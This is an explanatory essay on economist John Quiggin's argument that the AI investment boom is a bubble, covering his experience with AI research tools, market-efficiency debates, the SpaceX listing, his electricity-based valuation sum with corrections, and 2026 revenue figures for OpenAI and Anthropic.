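# John Quiggin on whether the AI investment boom is a bubble

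## What does John Quiggin say about the AI boom?

John Quiggin is a professor of economics at the University of Queensland in Australia. The university's *Professor John Quiggin* page lists decision theory, environmental economics and the theory of economic growth among his research fields. People outside his profession know him mainly for *Zombie Economics*, a book about economic doctrines that persist despite the evidence against them, and for more than twenty years of blogging. He posts on his own blog and on the group blog Crooked Timber, where he signs as John Q.

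Since 2022 Quiggin has written repeatedly about generative AI, systems that produce text, images or code on request. Those that work mainly with text, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, are called large language models (LLMs). Building and running them takes a great deal of capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived equipment and buildings, here mainly chips and data centres. Much of that money comes from the hyperscalers, the companies that build and run the largest data centres, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Quiggin uses the word more loosely to include the LLM developers OpenAI and Anthropic. His own term "hyperscaling" means building ever larger models and data centres in the expectation of vastly greater demand.

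Quiggin thinks that AI is useful but that investors will lose most of the money they have put into hyperscaling. He states this view most recently in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026), a short introduction, dated 29 November, to an essay he first published in 2005. He expects AI to transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and to leave others largely unchanged. He expects society to gain a lot, with some drawbacks, while the boom in data centres comes to "a shuddering halt".

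A bubble is a period in which assets sell for far more than the income they are likely to earn. AI could therefore be useful and still be in a bubble, and prices could stay high for years. Whether AI is useful, whether AI firms are overpriced and whether a crash is coming are separate questions, and Quiggin is surer about some than others. He has no doubt that AI is useful, and he is nearly as sure that AI firms are overpriced. In *AI Electricity use* (2026), a Crooked Timber post of 24 June, he worked out the revenue that stock market valuations would require and called the valuations "crazy", though he allowed that AI's future is unclear enough for someone to make a case for them. He also distrusts market prices in general, and took SpaceX's trillion-dollar listing as the end of the efficient markets hypothesis, the claim that prices reflect all available information.

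Quiggin's confidence that the boom will crash has varied. In a 2024 article, *AI won’t use as much electricity as we are told*, he thought it likely that the boom was already reaching a plateau. In May 2025 he wrote of its "likely collapse". By November 2026, with the boom still running, he thought collapse was the somewhat more plausible outcome, but added that "no one can tell for sure".

### What he has found AI good for

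Quiggin's first post on AI, *AI is coming for bullsh\*t jobs*, came out on 8 October 2022, some weeks before ChatGPT, though he later misremembered it as a reaction to ChatGPT. It discussed Jasper, a commercial program for writing advertising copy and blog posts. He asked Jasper to promote his own university and had a passable blurb within a couple of minutes. The blurb gave the university a world ranking of 28th, which he found suspicious, and a commenter gave the true figure as 54th. When he asked for a CV, Jasper invented visiting professorships at Harvard and MIT, a book and a different wife. He still expected such programs to speed up a great deal of routine writing, from press releases to management memos, without causing mass unemployment any time soon.

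Quiggin was less enthusiastic about AI in May 2023, when he commented on *Does AI threaten the future of human creativity?* (2023), a post by his Crooked Timber colleague Bertram. He wrote that LLM text is "by definition, mediocre", since the program guesses what the average piece of internet text answering a prompt would look like. His doubts were about creative writing, but later that day he agreed that LLMs would make big differences to work and education.

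His opinion of the tools rose in 2025, when he began using Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes a report with references. In *Not so deep thoughts about Deep AI*, the first of three posts about it, Quiggin (2025) asked it whether Canada should adopt the euro, giving little guidance beyond a request for an academic style. He found the answer pretty good, at least as a starting point. It left out developments under Donald Trump, which a search of academic writing would not have found, but it included the point that Canadians might become more open to a stable currency area if relations with the United States got much worse.

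Quiggin rated Deep Research's output as equal to the work of a competent research assistant or a standard consultant's report. He reckoned that a well-organised assistant with reasonable background knowledge could do the same job from home in a couple of days, if allowed to plagiarise freely as long as the sources were cited. Working from home is possible only because of decades of earlier time-savers, and Quiggin, who started out when photocopying an article was expensive and painful, sees Deep Research as another of these. He expected it to raise research productivity. In the same post, he judged that his 2022 forecast that AI would wipe out large categories of pointless jobs had probably overstated the effect.

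By September 2025, Quiggin was using Deep Research for a book arguing that nobody need worry about birth rates below replacement level. *Is Deep Research deep?* describes his routine. He asks a question, such as whether the theorists of the demographic transition expected population to stabilise eventually, and gets a fairly long answer with references in a format his bibliographic software can read. Because LLMs sometimes invent references, he asks for the identifying codes of each article and book, looks them all up immediately, and compares the summary with the abstract or with reviews. He called the tool "a big time-saver" compared with Google Scholar, which can miss literature that his search terms do not cover, but added that it was "still just doing summarisation".

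Quiggin's checking routine catches invented sources and gross misreadings, but not works that the tool never found. His third post, *Adventures with Deep Research* (about December 2025), gives an example from his research on housework in single-person households. Deep Research supplied data on how people use their time, handled a question about the effect of air fryers on men's cooking, and found a recent book by the sociologist Judy Wajcman that was new to him. It missed Ruth Schwartz Cowan's *More Work for Mother*. Quiggin noticed the omission because he already knew the book, but a newcomer to the field would not have noticed.

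The larger failure came when the typeset report was almost ready. Quiggin saw that the references were incomplete and asked the program to fix them, but each new draft lost more material and read worse than the one before. When he demanded an explanation, the program generated the answer that a model cannot reliably find or reproduce its own earlier drafts, even if a long conversation fits within its context window. That may well be right, but it is weak evidence about the cause because it came from the same program that had just failed. He recovered the last good version from automatic backups and resolved to keep the tool away from it.

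Quiggin kept using AI despite all this. In the June 2026 post he described himself as a heavy user, mainly for "enhanced search and testing ideas", on OpenAI's $20-a-month plan. As late as October, in *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), he mentioned finding one of his own old essays with AI "in its role as improved Google". His experience is that of one academic who uses AI mostly for searching and summarising, and much of it is with 2025 software. His November remark about coding and mathematics goes well beyond summarisation and is the largest change in his account of what AI can do.

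### About 1 per cent a year

Two days after the June post, Quiggin estimated in its seventeenth comment that AI will raise productivity growth by about 1 per cent a year, which he compared to the effect of mainframe computers, personal computers and the internet. He described this as large for an economic change, but said it would leave most of people's lives unchanged.

He gave no working for the figure, which depends on agentic use, where an AI carries out a long task in many steps by itself, bringing more of the incremental gains that LLMs have brought so far. Ten comments earlier, Quiggin had doubted this because a person can check an LLM's answers one at a time, whereas an agent's errors propagate. The estimate is also a forecast. In November 2026, in *Is the AI job apocalypse finally here?*, he saw "very little productivity growth" four years after the launch of ChatGPT, and recalled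 that the gains from computing arrived only in the 1990s, after some forty years, and did not last long.

### Who keeps the gain

Something as valuable as the internet can lose money for the people who paid for it, because competition pushes prices down. Suppose a firm pays $500 for a report that an AI can produce with $5 of computing, a saving of $495. A sole seller of AI could charge almost $500 and keep nearly all of that saving. Once a rival offers an equally good product, each seller gains by undercutting the other, and the price falls towards cost. The customer then keeps the $495, at least until its own competitors buy the same AI and cut their prices too, which passes the saving to the public. The price can even settle too low to repay the original investment, because once the model is trained and the data centre is built, a seller does better to accept any price above running costs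 than to sell nothing.

Quiggin has expected this outcome since at least May 2025, when he argued that LLMs are easy to copy. His evidence was DeepSeek, a Chinese LLM with a claimed development cost of $500 million, which cost users far less than ChatGPT and was an adequate substitute for most uses at the time. In November 2026 he said DeepSeek and the French company Mistral were only about a year behind the leaders, with a small fraction of the investment. Both offer "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. Quiggin suggested that LLMs may end up like email, which is essential to many people but doesn't make anyone a profit.

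Quiggin uses himself as an example. He pays $20 a month for tools that can save a couple of days of an assistant's wages on a single report, but OpenAI cannot charge him anything close to that saving. If it doubled its price, he would switch to a competitor, and if every provider charged $100 a month, he would buy a powerful computer and run a model at home. Alex SL, a commenter on the June post, added that the large software companies avoided this limit on their prices because leaving Excel or moving all its servers and databases is very hard for a business, while changing chatbots is rather easy.

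The weak point in this argument is the leading companies' one-year lead, because customers may pay well for the best model on their hardest work even if a lesser model is adequate for most uses. Another commenter, Thomas Gordon Hewitt, said his son writes software with open models for everything except the most challenging tasks. How much profit the leaders can make depends on what share of spending goes to such tasks.

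Quiggin does not calculate what share of the gain AI sellers would need, but his estimate can be used for a rough illustration. The illustration starts with US output of about $30 trillion a year, which AI raises by 1 per cent each year, compounding, with everything else fixed. If all AI sellers together want profits of $100 billion a year, those profits would support about $3 trillion of market value at 30 times yearly profit, the ratio Quiggin uses for valuations. The sellers would need sales of about $333 billion a year if 30 cents of each dollar of sales is profit, as he also assumes.

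| Year | Extra US output in that year | Share of it needed as profit | Share of it needed as sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300 billion | 33% | 111% |
| 3 | $909 billion | 11% | 37% |
| 5 | $1,530 billion | 6.5% | 22% |
| 10 | $3,139 billion | 3.2% | 11% |

Sellers could not reach the target in the first year, because customers would have to pay them more than they gained. By the tenth year, about a ninth of the gain would be enough. The productivity estimate alone therefore does not imply that investors lose, and it leaves room for very large profits. Quiggin's conclusion also requires either that competition limits sellers to a small share of the gains, or that the gains arrive too slowly for investors who paid up front for chips that, as he notes, "don't last that long". The calculation understates the gains available to sellers by counting only American ones, although sellers have customers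 all over the world. But it also favours sellers by assuming ten years of extra growth. If that growth stopped after three years, as a short-lived boost might, sellers would continue to need 37 per cent of the gain.

Falling prices need not reduce revenue, since people buy more of a thing when it gets cheaper. The elasticity of demand is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price drops by 1 per cent. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2005) applied this idea to computing as a whole. As computing gets cheaper, its share of the economy rises if the elasticity is above one and falls if it is below one. If the price of AI dropped to a tenth, for example, an elasticity of 1.2 would raise purchases about sixteenfold and revenue by 58 per cent, while an elasticity of 0.8 would raise purchases about sixfold and cut revenue by 37 per cent. A modest difference in how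 customers respond to lower prices can therefore determine whether the industry grows or shrinks, which is the knife-edge of the title.

Quiggin says that for decades the figure for computing has stayed so close to one that information technology's share of the economy has remained broadly constant. He accepts that super-intelligent agents would change that, and that AI would then grow fast enough to take over the economy. But he does not expect them soon, and in October 2026 he put superhuman AI, like fusion power, 20 years away. If it arrives sooner, sales could grow far beyond his calculations, though how much of the money reached investors would still depend on how many companies sold much the same thing.

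## Why does he distrust the stock market's valuation of AI firms?

Quiggin thinks AI firms are overpriced, but an influential theory in economics implies that he should defer to the investors who buy their shares. The efficient markets hypothesis holds that the market price of an asset is the best available estimate of its value. For a company's shares, that value is its expected future profits, discounted for the wait. If the hypothesis is right, a trillion-dollar valuation of an AI company is evidence that large profits are coming, and a sceptic who cannot see where they would come from has probably missed something.

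Quiggin rejects the stronger version of the efficient markets hypothesis, which claims that prices are right. He accepts the weak version, which claims only that past price movements don't help predict future ones. In *Bookblogging* (2009), a draft section of *Zombie Economics* (2010), he agreed that the weak version broadly fits the evidence, since nobody has found a simple and reliable way to beat the market. But prices can be unpredictable and still be wrong. He pointed out that share prices swing much more than the stronger version would allow, and that the euro traded at anything from 85 US cents to $1.50 in its first decade, although price levels in Europe and America were quite stable.

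### The dot-com boom

The 2009 draft relies most heavily on the boom in internet companies, or dot-coms, in the late 1990s. Netscape, which made an early web browser, planned to sell its first shares at $14 each but doubled the price at the last minute. Buyers still pushed the shares to $75 on the first day of trading. The company never had a profitable year. The Nasdaq exchange was at the centre of the speculation, and its index passed 5,000 in March 2000 and then fell below 2,000.

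Quiggin argued that some dot-coms might have achieved everything in their business plans, but they could not all have done so. Suppose five online retailers each sell shares on the expectation of winning 40 per cent of the same market. Each plan may be reasonable on its own, but together the five share prices would be justified only if the market were twice its actual size.

Defenders of the hypothesis had argued that earlier bubbles occurred because investors lacked information or sceptics had no way to bet against the price. Quiggin thinks neither explanation fits the dot-com bubble. The financial press covered dot-com companies obsessively, and the fund manager Julian Robertson bet against them by selling short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. Robertson lost billions when prices rose further in 1999.

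Quiggin's verdict on individual companies was too harsh. In 2009 he named Google as the only company from the period with large and growing profits, and by 2018 he also cited Amazon. But people who bought the whole sector at its peak did badly for a very long time. In *Bitcoin’s belated bust* (2018), he wrote that the Nasdaq index was still below its 2000 peak after inflation. A commenter, RJB, cited a chart that put it 15 per cent above that peak. Even on that figure, investors in a technology that had changed the world gained less than 1 per cent a year over eighteen years, before dividends.

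### Bitcoin

Quiggin thought Bitcoin was a clearer test of the efficient markets hypothesis than the dot-coms, which could pass for a reasonable gamble on the internet, because Bitcoin produces no income. In *The Bitcoin Bubble and a Bad Hypothesis*, a 2013 article for The National Interest, he compared it with other things people have used as money. People can smoke tobacco, make jewellery from gold and pay US taxes in dollars, so each has some value apart from its use in trade. Bitcoin has no such use, and he put its true value at zero. If the hypothesis were right, well-informed speculators would have sold it short until the price collapsed. All the bitcoins in existence were then worth about $1 billion, little enough for one very rich investor to bet against.

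By the time Quiggin wrote *What Bitcoin Reveals About Financial Markets* (2018) for the New York Times, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange had opened trading in Bitcoin futures, which are contracts to buy or sell at a set price on a later date. This made it easier for sceptics to bet against Bitcoin, yet its price at first went up. Quiggin argued that the efficient market hypothesis fails whether or not Bitcoin has value. If Bitcoin is worthless, traders in the world's most sophisticated markets have mispriced it. If it is valuable simply because people value it, asset prices are arbitrary, and investors could price any company in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, without regard to what it will earn.

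Readers raised several objections when he reprinted the article in *Bitcoin kills the efficient market hypothesis* (2018). Josie Wexler asked why Bitcoin's value could not come from its usefulness to criminals, and Quiggin replied that the article had covered this by mentioning that the FBI had closed Silk Road, a drug market that ran on Bitcoin. Tim Worstall's objection, that a gamble has real value before it fails, matters more for AI. A ticket with a one-in-ten chance of paying $1,000 is worth about $100 until the draw, although nine such tickets in ten end up worthless. Quiggin answered that almost everyone now conceded that Bitcoin could not work as a currency, so no chance of a payoff remained. He could not give that answer about AI companies, which have some chance of enormous profits.

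### From Bitcoin to SpaceX

In his post *One big grift* (15 June 2026), Quiggin argued that share buyers had begun to do what he had described in 2018 as a possibility. Bitcoin had failed as a currency and kept a price only because people continued to value it. Banks such as Goldman Sachs resisted crypto for quite a while, then gave in as the rewards grew and the industry gained political power. Crypto became respectable enough for exchange-traded funds, which anyone can buy through a stockbroker. Buyers applied the same logic to "meme stocks" such as GameStop, a video-game retailer whose shares soared on small investors' enthusiasm, then to AI companies, and finally to SpaceX.

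SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, also owns the satellite broadband service Starlink and the chatbot Grok. The Daily Parker's *It was the age of foolishness* (2026), a personal blog post, gave SpaceX's valuation at listing as $1.77 trillion, and NDTV's *Inside the rational frenzy driving the AI super cycle* put it at $2.1 trillion. Only Starlink made money, about $4.4 billion in the previous year. If the rest of the company had broken even, the higher valuation would be about 480 times yearly profit, but the company as a whole was losing money. The economist Brad DeLong (2026), in *Bloomberg Reporters & Editors Have Some Wry Fun with Their SpaceX IPO*, quoted a Bloomberg report of a $4.3 billion loss and calculated a price–earnings ratio of −117.6 at a valuation of $2 trillion. That ratio implies a loss of about $17 billion a year, so the $4.3 billion was probably for a single quarter.

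According to Quiggin, Goldman Sachs claims that SpaceX will grow a hundredfold by 2030, though he does not specify whether this means sales, profits or something else. SpaceX would have to grow by a factor of about 2.5 every year for five years. Quiggin calls the claim "patently absurd". He argues that satellite internet will never be huge, and that Europe and China are developing alternatives. Starlink's satellites last only five years, so the business could be in sharp decline by 2030. He also thinks Starship, the company's largest rocket, probably won't get people to the Moon and wouldn't make much money if it did. Grok, in his view, lags behind other chatbots and exposes the company to legal claims in Europe.

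He also argued that Musk had achieved everything of value by 2020, when his fortune was $24 billion, and that this fortune had since multiplied fifty times. The first commenter on the post thought this selective because it left out the reusable Falcon 9 rocket, an idea the traditional space industry had dismissed for decades. That objection is a good reason to question Quiggin's confident dismissal of Starship, but it does little to support a hundredfold forecast. Paul Krugman, in *Hype and Glory*, also compared SpaceX with Bitcoin, but he noted that SpaceX has one profitable division and thought that only "incredible growth" at Starlink could justify the price.

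Quiggin complained more broadly that the institutions that are supposed to keep prices sensible "have given up trying". The Nasdaq's treatment of SpaceX gives him some support. According to Social Europe's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX IPO is funded by other people’s pensions*, SpaceX joined the Nasdaq 100 index within days of listing, without the usual one-year delay and profit test. Index funds, which hold every share in an index, must then buy it at whatever price it has reached, so their purchases carry no information about future profits. In *SpaceX Takes Off*, the Clark Center asked a panel of finance economists whether such demand would cause substantial overvaluation in the days after the listing. Weighted by confidence, 46 per cent agreed, 29 per cent disagreed and the rest were uncertain. John Campbell of Harvard argued that any such effect might not last.

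SpaceX is an extreme case. In *One big grift*, Quiggin conceded that someone could make a case for AI shares, but nine days later he saw "simply no way" for demand to grow enough to support their valuations. His account of the dot-coms suggests how these seemingly inconsistent statements might fit together. He wrote in 2018 that it had been easy to make a case for any one dot-com, and in 2009 that the sector as a whole could not have justified its prices. His June 2026 sum likewise adds up several companies competing for much the same customers, though he does not draw this connection himself.

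### Share prices now and in 2000

Quiggin's posts on AI seem to rarely draw a parallel with dot-com share prices. The closest is a 2024 comparison between forecasts of AI's electricity use and a 1999 Forbes prediction that personal computers would take half of US electricity within a decade. Others have compared the prices directly, mostly with the price–earnings ratio, a company's market value divided by its yearly profit. *The big question for 2026*, from the investment platform interactive investor, found large technology companies far cheaper than in 2000. DSHR's Blog (2026) quoted a less reassuring figure from strategists at the investment bank Panmure Liberum, who divided the price of the S&P 500 by its average inflation-adjusted profits over ten years.

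| Price–earnings ratio | In 2000 | Recently |
|---|---|---|
| Technology shares | 60–70 (Nasdaq) | 26 (largest technology firms) |
| Leading equipment supplier | about 135 (Cisco) | 44 (Nvidia) |
| S&P 500, using ten-year average profits | 44.2 | 41.0 (July 2026) |

Cisco sold the equipment that directed internet traffic, much as Nvidia now sells the chips that run AI. The gap between valuations then and now is very wide when share prices are compared with one year's profits, but it almost disappears when they are compared with ten years' profits. On the ten-year measure, the S&P 500's multiple in July 2026 was well above the 32.6 it reached in 1929. Roger Montgomery's *The artificial intelligence bubble sounds the alarm* (2025) includes a chart by the economist Torsten Slok that puts the ten largest companies in the S&P 500 on a higher multiple of their expected profits than the ten largest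 in 2000. This is consistent with technology shares being more expensive in 2000, because the ten largest companies then were not all technology companies.

The choice of measure matters because current profits are unusually high, and a price-to-profit ratio based on one very good year can make shares look cheap. A company worth $2,600 with a profit of $100 has a ratio of 26, but if its profit fell to $65, the ratio at the same price would be 40. Panmure Liberum's strategists found US profits 1.8 standard deviations above their long-run trend, compared with less than one in both 1929 and 2000. The main argument against comparing AI with the dot-coms also relies on high profits, since Netscape never had a profitable year, while the largest technology companies earn a great deal.

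John Higgins, chief markets economist at Capital Economics, went further in March 2026. Rogelberg (2026), in *One AI bubble has already burst*, reported his view that the bubble in AI share prices was already over but a "rare" second kind was still growing, and his warning that AI companies' soaring earnings might not be sustainable. Nvidia's quarterly revenue, for example, had risen 73 per cent in a year, but much of it came from the data-centre spending that Quiggin expects to stop. Pointing to AI firms' profits is therefore a good answer to the charge that AI is another Netscape, but a weaker answer to the charge that the profits themselves depend on the boom.

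### What would the right price be?

Anyone who calls a price wrong needs an estimate of the right one. *The Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2000), a Reserve Bank of Australia survey, mentions a "bad model" problem in research on whether markets are efficient. When a share price differs from what an economist's model predicts, either the market or the model may be wrong. Quiggin hardly needed a model for Bitcoin, because an asset that will never produce income or serve any other purpose is worth nothing. For AI companies, he needs a forecast of what customers will pay, and he offers a rough calculation of the profits that a trillion-dollar valuation requires. His general case against efficient markets removes a reason to trust the current price, but it cannot show that the price is too high.

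Forecasts based on a company's existing products can also miss where its profits will come from. FT Alphaville, in *A Huge Ever Growing Pulsating IPO*, noted that Amazon's original prospectus mentioned servers only once, as something that might catch a virus. Renting out servers now brings in nearly 60 per cent of Amazon's operating profit. A careful analyst in 1997 could have examined Amazon part by part, as Quiggin did with SpaceX, and seen only a bookseller. But Amazon is the exception people remember, and hundreds of other dot-coms never found a second business. Quiggin's argument about the whole sector can still hold if one or two AI firms succeed as Amazon did, as long as the winners' gains do not cover the losses on everything else.

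### Overpriced for how long?

Bitcoin is a problem for Quiggin as well as for the efficient markets hypothesis. If an asset can keep its price just because people value it, overvaluation alone gives no reason to expect a crash. In 2013 he wrote that Bitcoin would reach zero "sooner or later, but it is impossible to say when". By November 2018 it had dropped from nearly $20,000 to about $4,000, still about forty times its price when he wrote the article. Quiggin acknowledged that anyone who had bet on his view in 2013 would have lost money. In *One big grift*, nearly eight years later, he did not predict Bitcoin's collapse and treated its survival as what needed explaining.

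In a comment on the 2018 reprint, a reader, J-D, suggested a way to reconcile the two ideas. Shares in a Ponzi scheme, which pays its early investors with the money of later ones, will be worthless one day. But nobody knows when the supply of new investors will run out, so today's price may still be the best guide to next week's. Investors may therefore be unable to profit from knowing that the price is too high, but society may still be unwise to allocate its capital according to such prices. This fits Quiggin's acceptance of the weak version of the hypothesis, so he can call AI shares overpriced without claiming to know when they will fall.

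Quiggin has similarly declined to name a date. In a comment on DeLong's newsletter, he wrote that the valuations of AI hyperscalers "look restrained" beside that of Tesla, which had falling sales and a share price of 100 times earnings. He added, "Sooner or later this will stop, but who can say when?" By "this" he meant all of what he regards as an American grift, including crypto and the Trump presidency, so he was not making a forecast about AI in particular.

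Overvaluation alone is therefore not enough reason to expect a crash in AI shares. Another possible reason is that loss-making AI developers have to keep raising money for chips and data centres, and investors can refuse to provide it, whereas someone who owns Bitcoin can just keep it. Companies like Microsoft and Google are under less pressure because they make large profits from other businesses. Overvaluation can also end slowly. If a company's shares cost 40 times its profit and the price stays flat while profits grow by 10 per cent a year, the ratio falls to 20 in a little over seven years. The shareholders would have made a poor investment without the shares ever crashing.

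## Can AI companies earn enough to justify the investment?

Quiggin makes his fullest attempt to work out what AI firms would have to earn in his post of 24 June 2026. He starts with the electricity AI uses now, estimates how much the business must grow to justify share prices, and converts the answer back into electricity. He gets half of US electricity demand, which he calls "utterly impossible".

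### The sum

Quiggin takes his starting figures from a summary of OpenAI's 2025 accounts by Ed Zitron, a writer and persistent critic of the AI industry. OpenAI's cost of revenue, its direct spending on serving customers, was about $8 billion. Quiggin assumes that a quarter of this, $2 billion, pays for electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. That buys 20 billion kilowatt-hours (20 terawatt-hours, or TWh), which is about what two large power stations produce in a year and about 0.5 per cent of US demand. He doubles this to 1 per cent to cover the rest of the American AI industry.

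At a share price of 30 times yearly profit, a company worth $1 trillion has to earn about $33 billion a year, which Quiggin rounds to $30 billion. If 30 per cent of revenue is profit, the company needs revenue of $100 billion and has costs of $70 billion. Those costs are about nine times OpenAI's $8 billion, and he rounds the multiple up to ten. He then raises it to about 50 by adding Anthropic and the "AI-boosted" valuations of Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, and 50 times 1 per cent is half of US demand.

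Quiggin's electricity assumptions seem reasonable. Garrett Wollman, a commenter whose employer shares a research data centre in Massachusetts, reported paying 11.5 cents a kilowatt-hour plus a charge for peak demand, in a state where power is not cheap. Alex SL thought electricity must be well over half the cost of revenue, and Quiggin replied that chips and buildings are the other large costs. If electricity's share were higher, the estimates of present and future use would rise in the same proportion, so the multiple of 50 would not change.

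### Checking it

In the last step, Quiggin mistakenly applies the multiple of 50 to the whole industry's 1 per cent of US electricity, although he measures the tenfold increase against OpenAI alone, which uses 0.5 per cent. Applying it to OpenAI's 0.5 per cent gives 25 per cent. A direct calculation gives a similar answer. Five times $70 billion is $350 billion of costs, and a quarter of that buys 875 TWh, or about 22 per cent of US demand.

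He also compares two different kinds of cost. The $70 billion is everything a company spends, including research, salaries and marketing, while the $8 billion covers only the service to customers. If that service made up 60 per cent of total costs, for example, it would use electricity equal to about 13 per cent of US demand. Training new models takes power too, so the right figure is probably between 13 and 22 per cent. Quiggin also doesn't show how he gets from ten times to fifty. That step implies that about $5 trillion of market value depends on AI, but he doesn't say how much of this he assigns to each company.

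A commenter called Trader Joe thought the 30 per cent margin was too low. He said the prospectuses of Anthropic and xAI, the Musk company behind Grok, assume long-term margins closer to 50 per cent, and that most large technology businesses already earn that much. He can't have taken Anthropic's figure from its public prospectus, which came out only in late October. He also didn't say whether he meant profit before or after tax. The price–earnings ratio uses profit after tax, and the 21 per cent US corporate tax would cut a 50 per cent pre-tax margin to about 40 per cent. The table shows the effect of each margin. It uses $33.3 billion of profit per $1 trillion of value, so its first row is slightly higher than Quiggin's rounded figures.

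| Profit margin | Revenue needed per $1 trillion of value | Costs per $1 trillion | Electricity for $5 trillion, as share of US demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $111 billion | $78 billion | 24% |
| 40% | $83 billion | $50 billion | 16% |
| 50% | $67 billion | $33 billion | 10% |

Quiggin calculates what profit would justify a trillion-dollar valuation today, but he leaves out the return investors want while they wait for that profit. This makes his calculation too generous to the companies. If investors wait five years and want 10 per cent a year, a company valued at $1 trillion today has to be worth $1.61 trillion by then and earn about $54 billion.

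Even a tenth of US electricity would be an enormous new load, but the corrected calculation no longer shows that the growth is impossible. The revenue column is more useful because Quiggin's case depends on whether customers will pay enough. AI companies would need about $330 billion to $560 billion a year from customers to justify $5 trillion of value.

### Will customers pay?

Quiggin thought in June that AI companies would not earn enough to justify the investment. The two largest independent developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have since reported their results for July to September 2026. The figures below come from *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) and *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). The adjusted margin is operating profit as a share of revenue, excluding certain costs. Anthropic excludes share-based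 pay and some charitable charges.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin, second quarter | 19% | −150% |
| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter | 15% | −109% |

Together the two companies took in $27 billion in the quarter, or $108 billion at a yearly rate. That is more than the $100 billion Quiggin required for each $1 trillion of value, and the quarter ended barely three months after his post. Anthropic's revenue had been $1.4 billion a year earlier. The total is slightly approximate because Anthropic includes sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. To justify a value of $5 trillion by themselves, the two companies would need to increase their revenue between three and five times, though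 Google, Meta and SpaceX would presumably supply some of the revenue.

Quiggin underrated this growth partly because he reasoned from consumers. He argued that OpenAI, with 900 million weekly users, had little room to find more, and that most people he knows use the free version and are unlikely to pay. He may well be right about them. Landymore (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that OpenAI started showing advertisements in February and that by August they were bringing in about $1 billion a year. This is roughly 2 per cent of the $50 billion annual rate of revenue the company claimed for the end of September. But OpenAI's president said in November that most of its revenue now came from businesses, and a business that pays a programmer's salary can afford far more than $20 a month.

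Quiggin considered businesses as a source of revenue but dismissed them because of "tokenmaxxing", a fad for using as many tokens as possible. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and developers usually charge businesses by the token. According to New Left Review, companies published rankings of the employees who used the most tokens. Uber spent its annual AI budget in one quarter, and firms including Amazon and Meta then capped usage. Quiggin took the end of the fad as a sign that business demand had been inflated. Kenny Easwaran replied in the comments that the fad was a temporary mistake about incentives, and that the people he knew were doing more with the models even after companies pulled back.

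Third-quarter figures mostly support Easwaran. Anthropic's growth slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent, and the caps may have contributed. But OpenAI's growth rose over the same period from 18 per cent to almost 50 per cent. Quiggin nevertheless wrote in mid-November, after both companies' figures were out, that data centres were a bet on "future demand that has yet to emerge". That is hard to defend as a description of AI sales, though demand large enough to pay for all the data centres has not emerged.

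### Agents and their errors

Much of the disagreement about future demand concerns AI agents. Thomas Gordon Hewitt, commenting on Quiggin's post, pointed out that agents can start other agents and work for days on a piece of software, so only the user's budget limits demand. D. S. Battistoli cited a February 2026 estimate that an agent uses 50 to 500 times as many tokens per task as a chat.

Quiggin answered that businesses would pay for so much computing only if agents did marvellous things, and he doubted that agents would, because their errors propagate. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and one mistake ruins the task, it completes a hundred steps correctly only 37 per cent of the time. But the problem can shrink quickly as accuracy improves, since at 99.9 per cent per step the agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

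People can also check on an agent while it works. Another commenter, marcel proust, described relatives who use Anthropic's Claude for three or four hours at a stretch, reviewing its work for several minutes out of every twenty and doing other things in between. Alex SL was unpersuaded. He would rather do such a job himself in 20 minutes, and wondered how anyone who lacked the skill to do it unaided could know that the result was right.

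His question matters less in programming, where running the code exposes many of the mistakes, and Landymore credits coding tools for Anthropic's lead among corporate customers. Bloomberg's reporters, whom Dina cites, attribute OpenAI's recovery partly to a bigger push into agents. Businesses are therefore buying a lot of agentic AI despite its errors. It is less clear whether it is worth what they pay, since a firm can spend heavily for a year or two before it knows what it has gained.

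### Falling prices

Quiggin's argument that customers can easily switch to a cheaper model is about prices as much as demand. He thinks open-weight models are about a year behind, but this may understate the competition, because Hewitt put the gap at four to eight months and expected "near comodity prices". Chatham House's *Low-cost Chinese AI models forge ahead, even in the US* (2025) had already described Chinese models as quickly gaining a following worldwide.

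Prices have fallen. Anthropic's filing attributes a loss of about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters to price reductions on new models and contractual discounts. That is about 3.5 per cent of its third-quarter revenue, and extra usage added many times that amount. OpenAI's revenue rose by half in a quarter when it made what Bloomberg called aggressive price cuts. Battistoli had argued in June that cheaper tokens were leading customers to spend more in total. The Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons made a similar observation about coal when steam engines became more efficient. The companies' figures are consistent with Battistoli's argument, but both companies also released better models during the year, so the figures do not show how much customers bought because of lower prices.

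### Revenue is growing faster than profit

Quiggin's argument about profit is stronger. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, because its operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion. According to Nolan, the company mainly blames computing that it bought at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. It also recorded $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations to charity. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes (debt that holders can exchange for shares), which has little to do with how the business performed.

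Anthropic's adjusted figures look better but still fall well short of what Quiggin's calculation requires. Adjusted profit was about $2.2 billion in the second quarter, or 19 per cent of revenue, and about $2.5 billion in the third, or 15 per cent. Revenue grew by $5.4 billion and adjusted profit by only about $0.3 billion, so the company kept roughly 6 cents of each extra dollar. Quiggin assumed 30 cents and Trader Joe 50. The adjusted figures also make the company look more profitable than it is, because they exclude staff pay in shares, which reduces existing shareholders' stake in the company. The margin could recover if cheaper long-term capacity replaces short-term capacity, as Anthropic expects.

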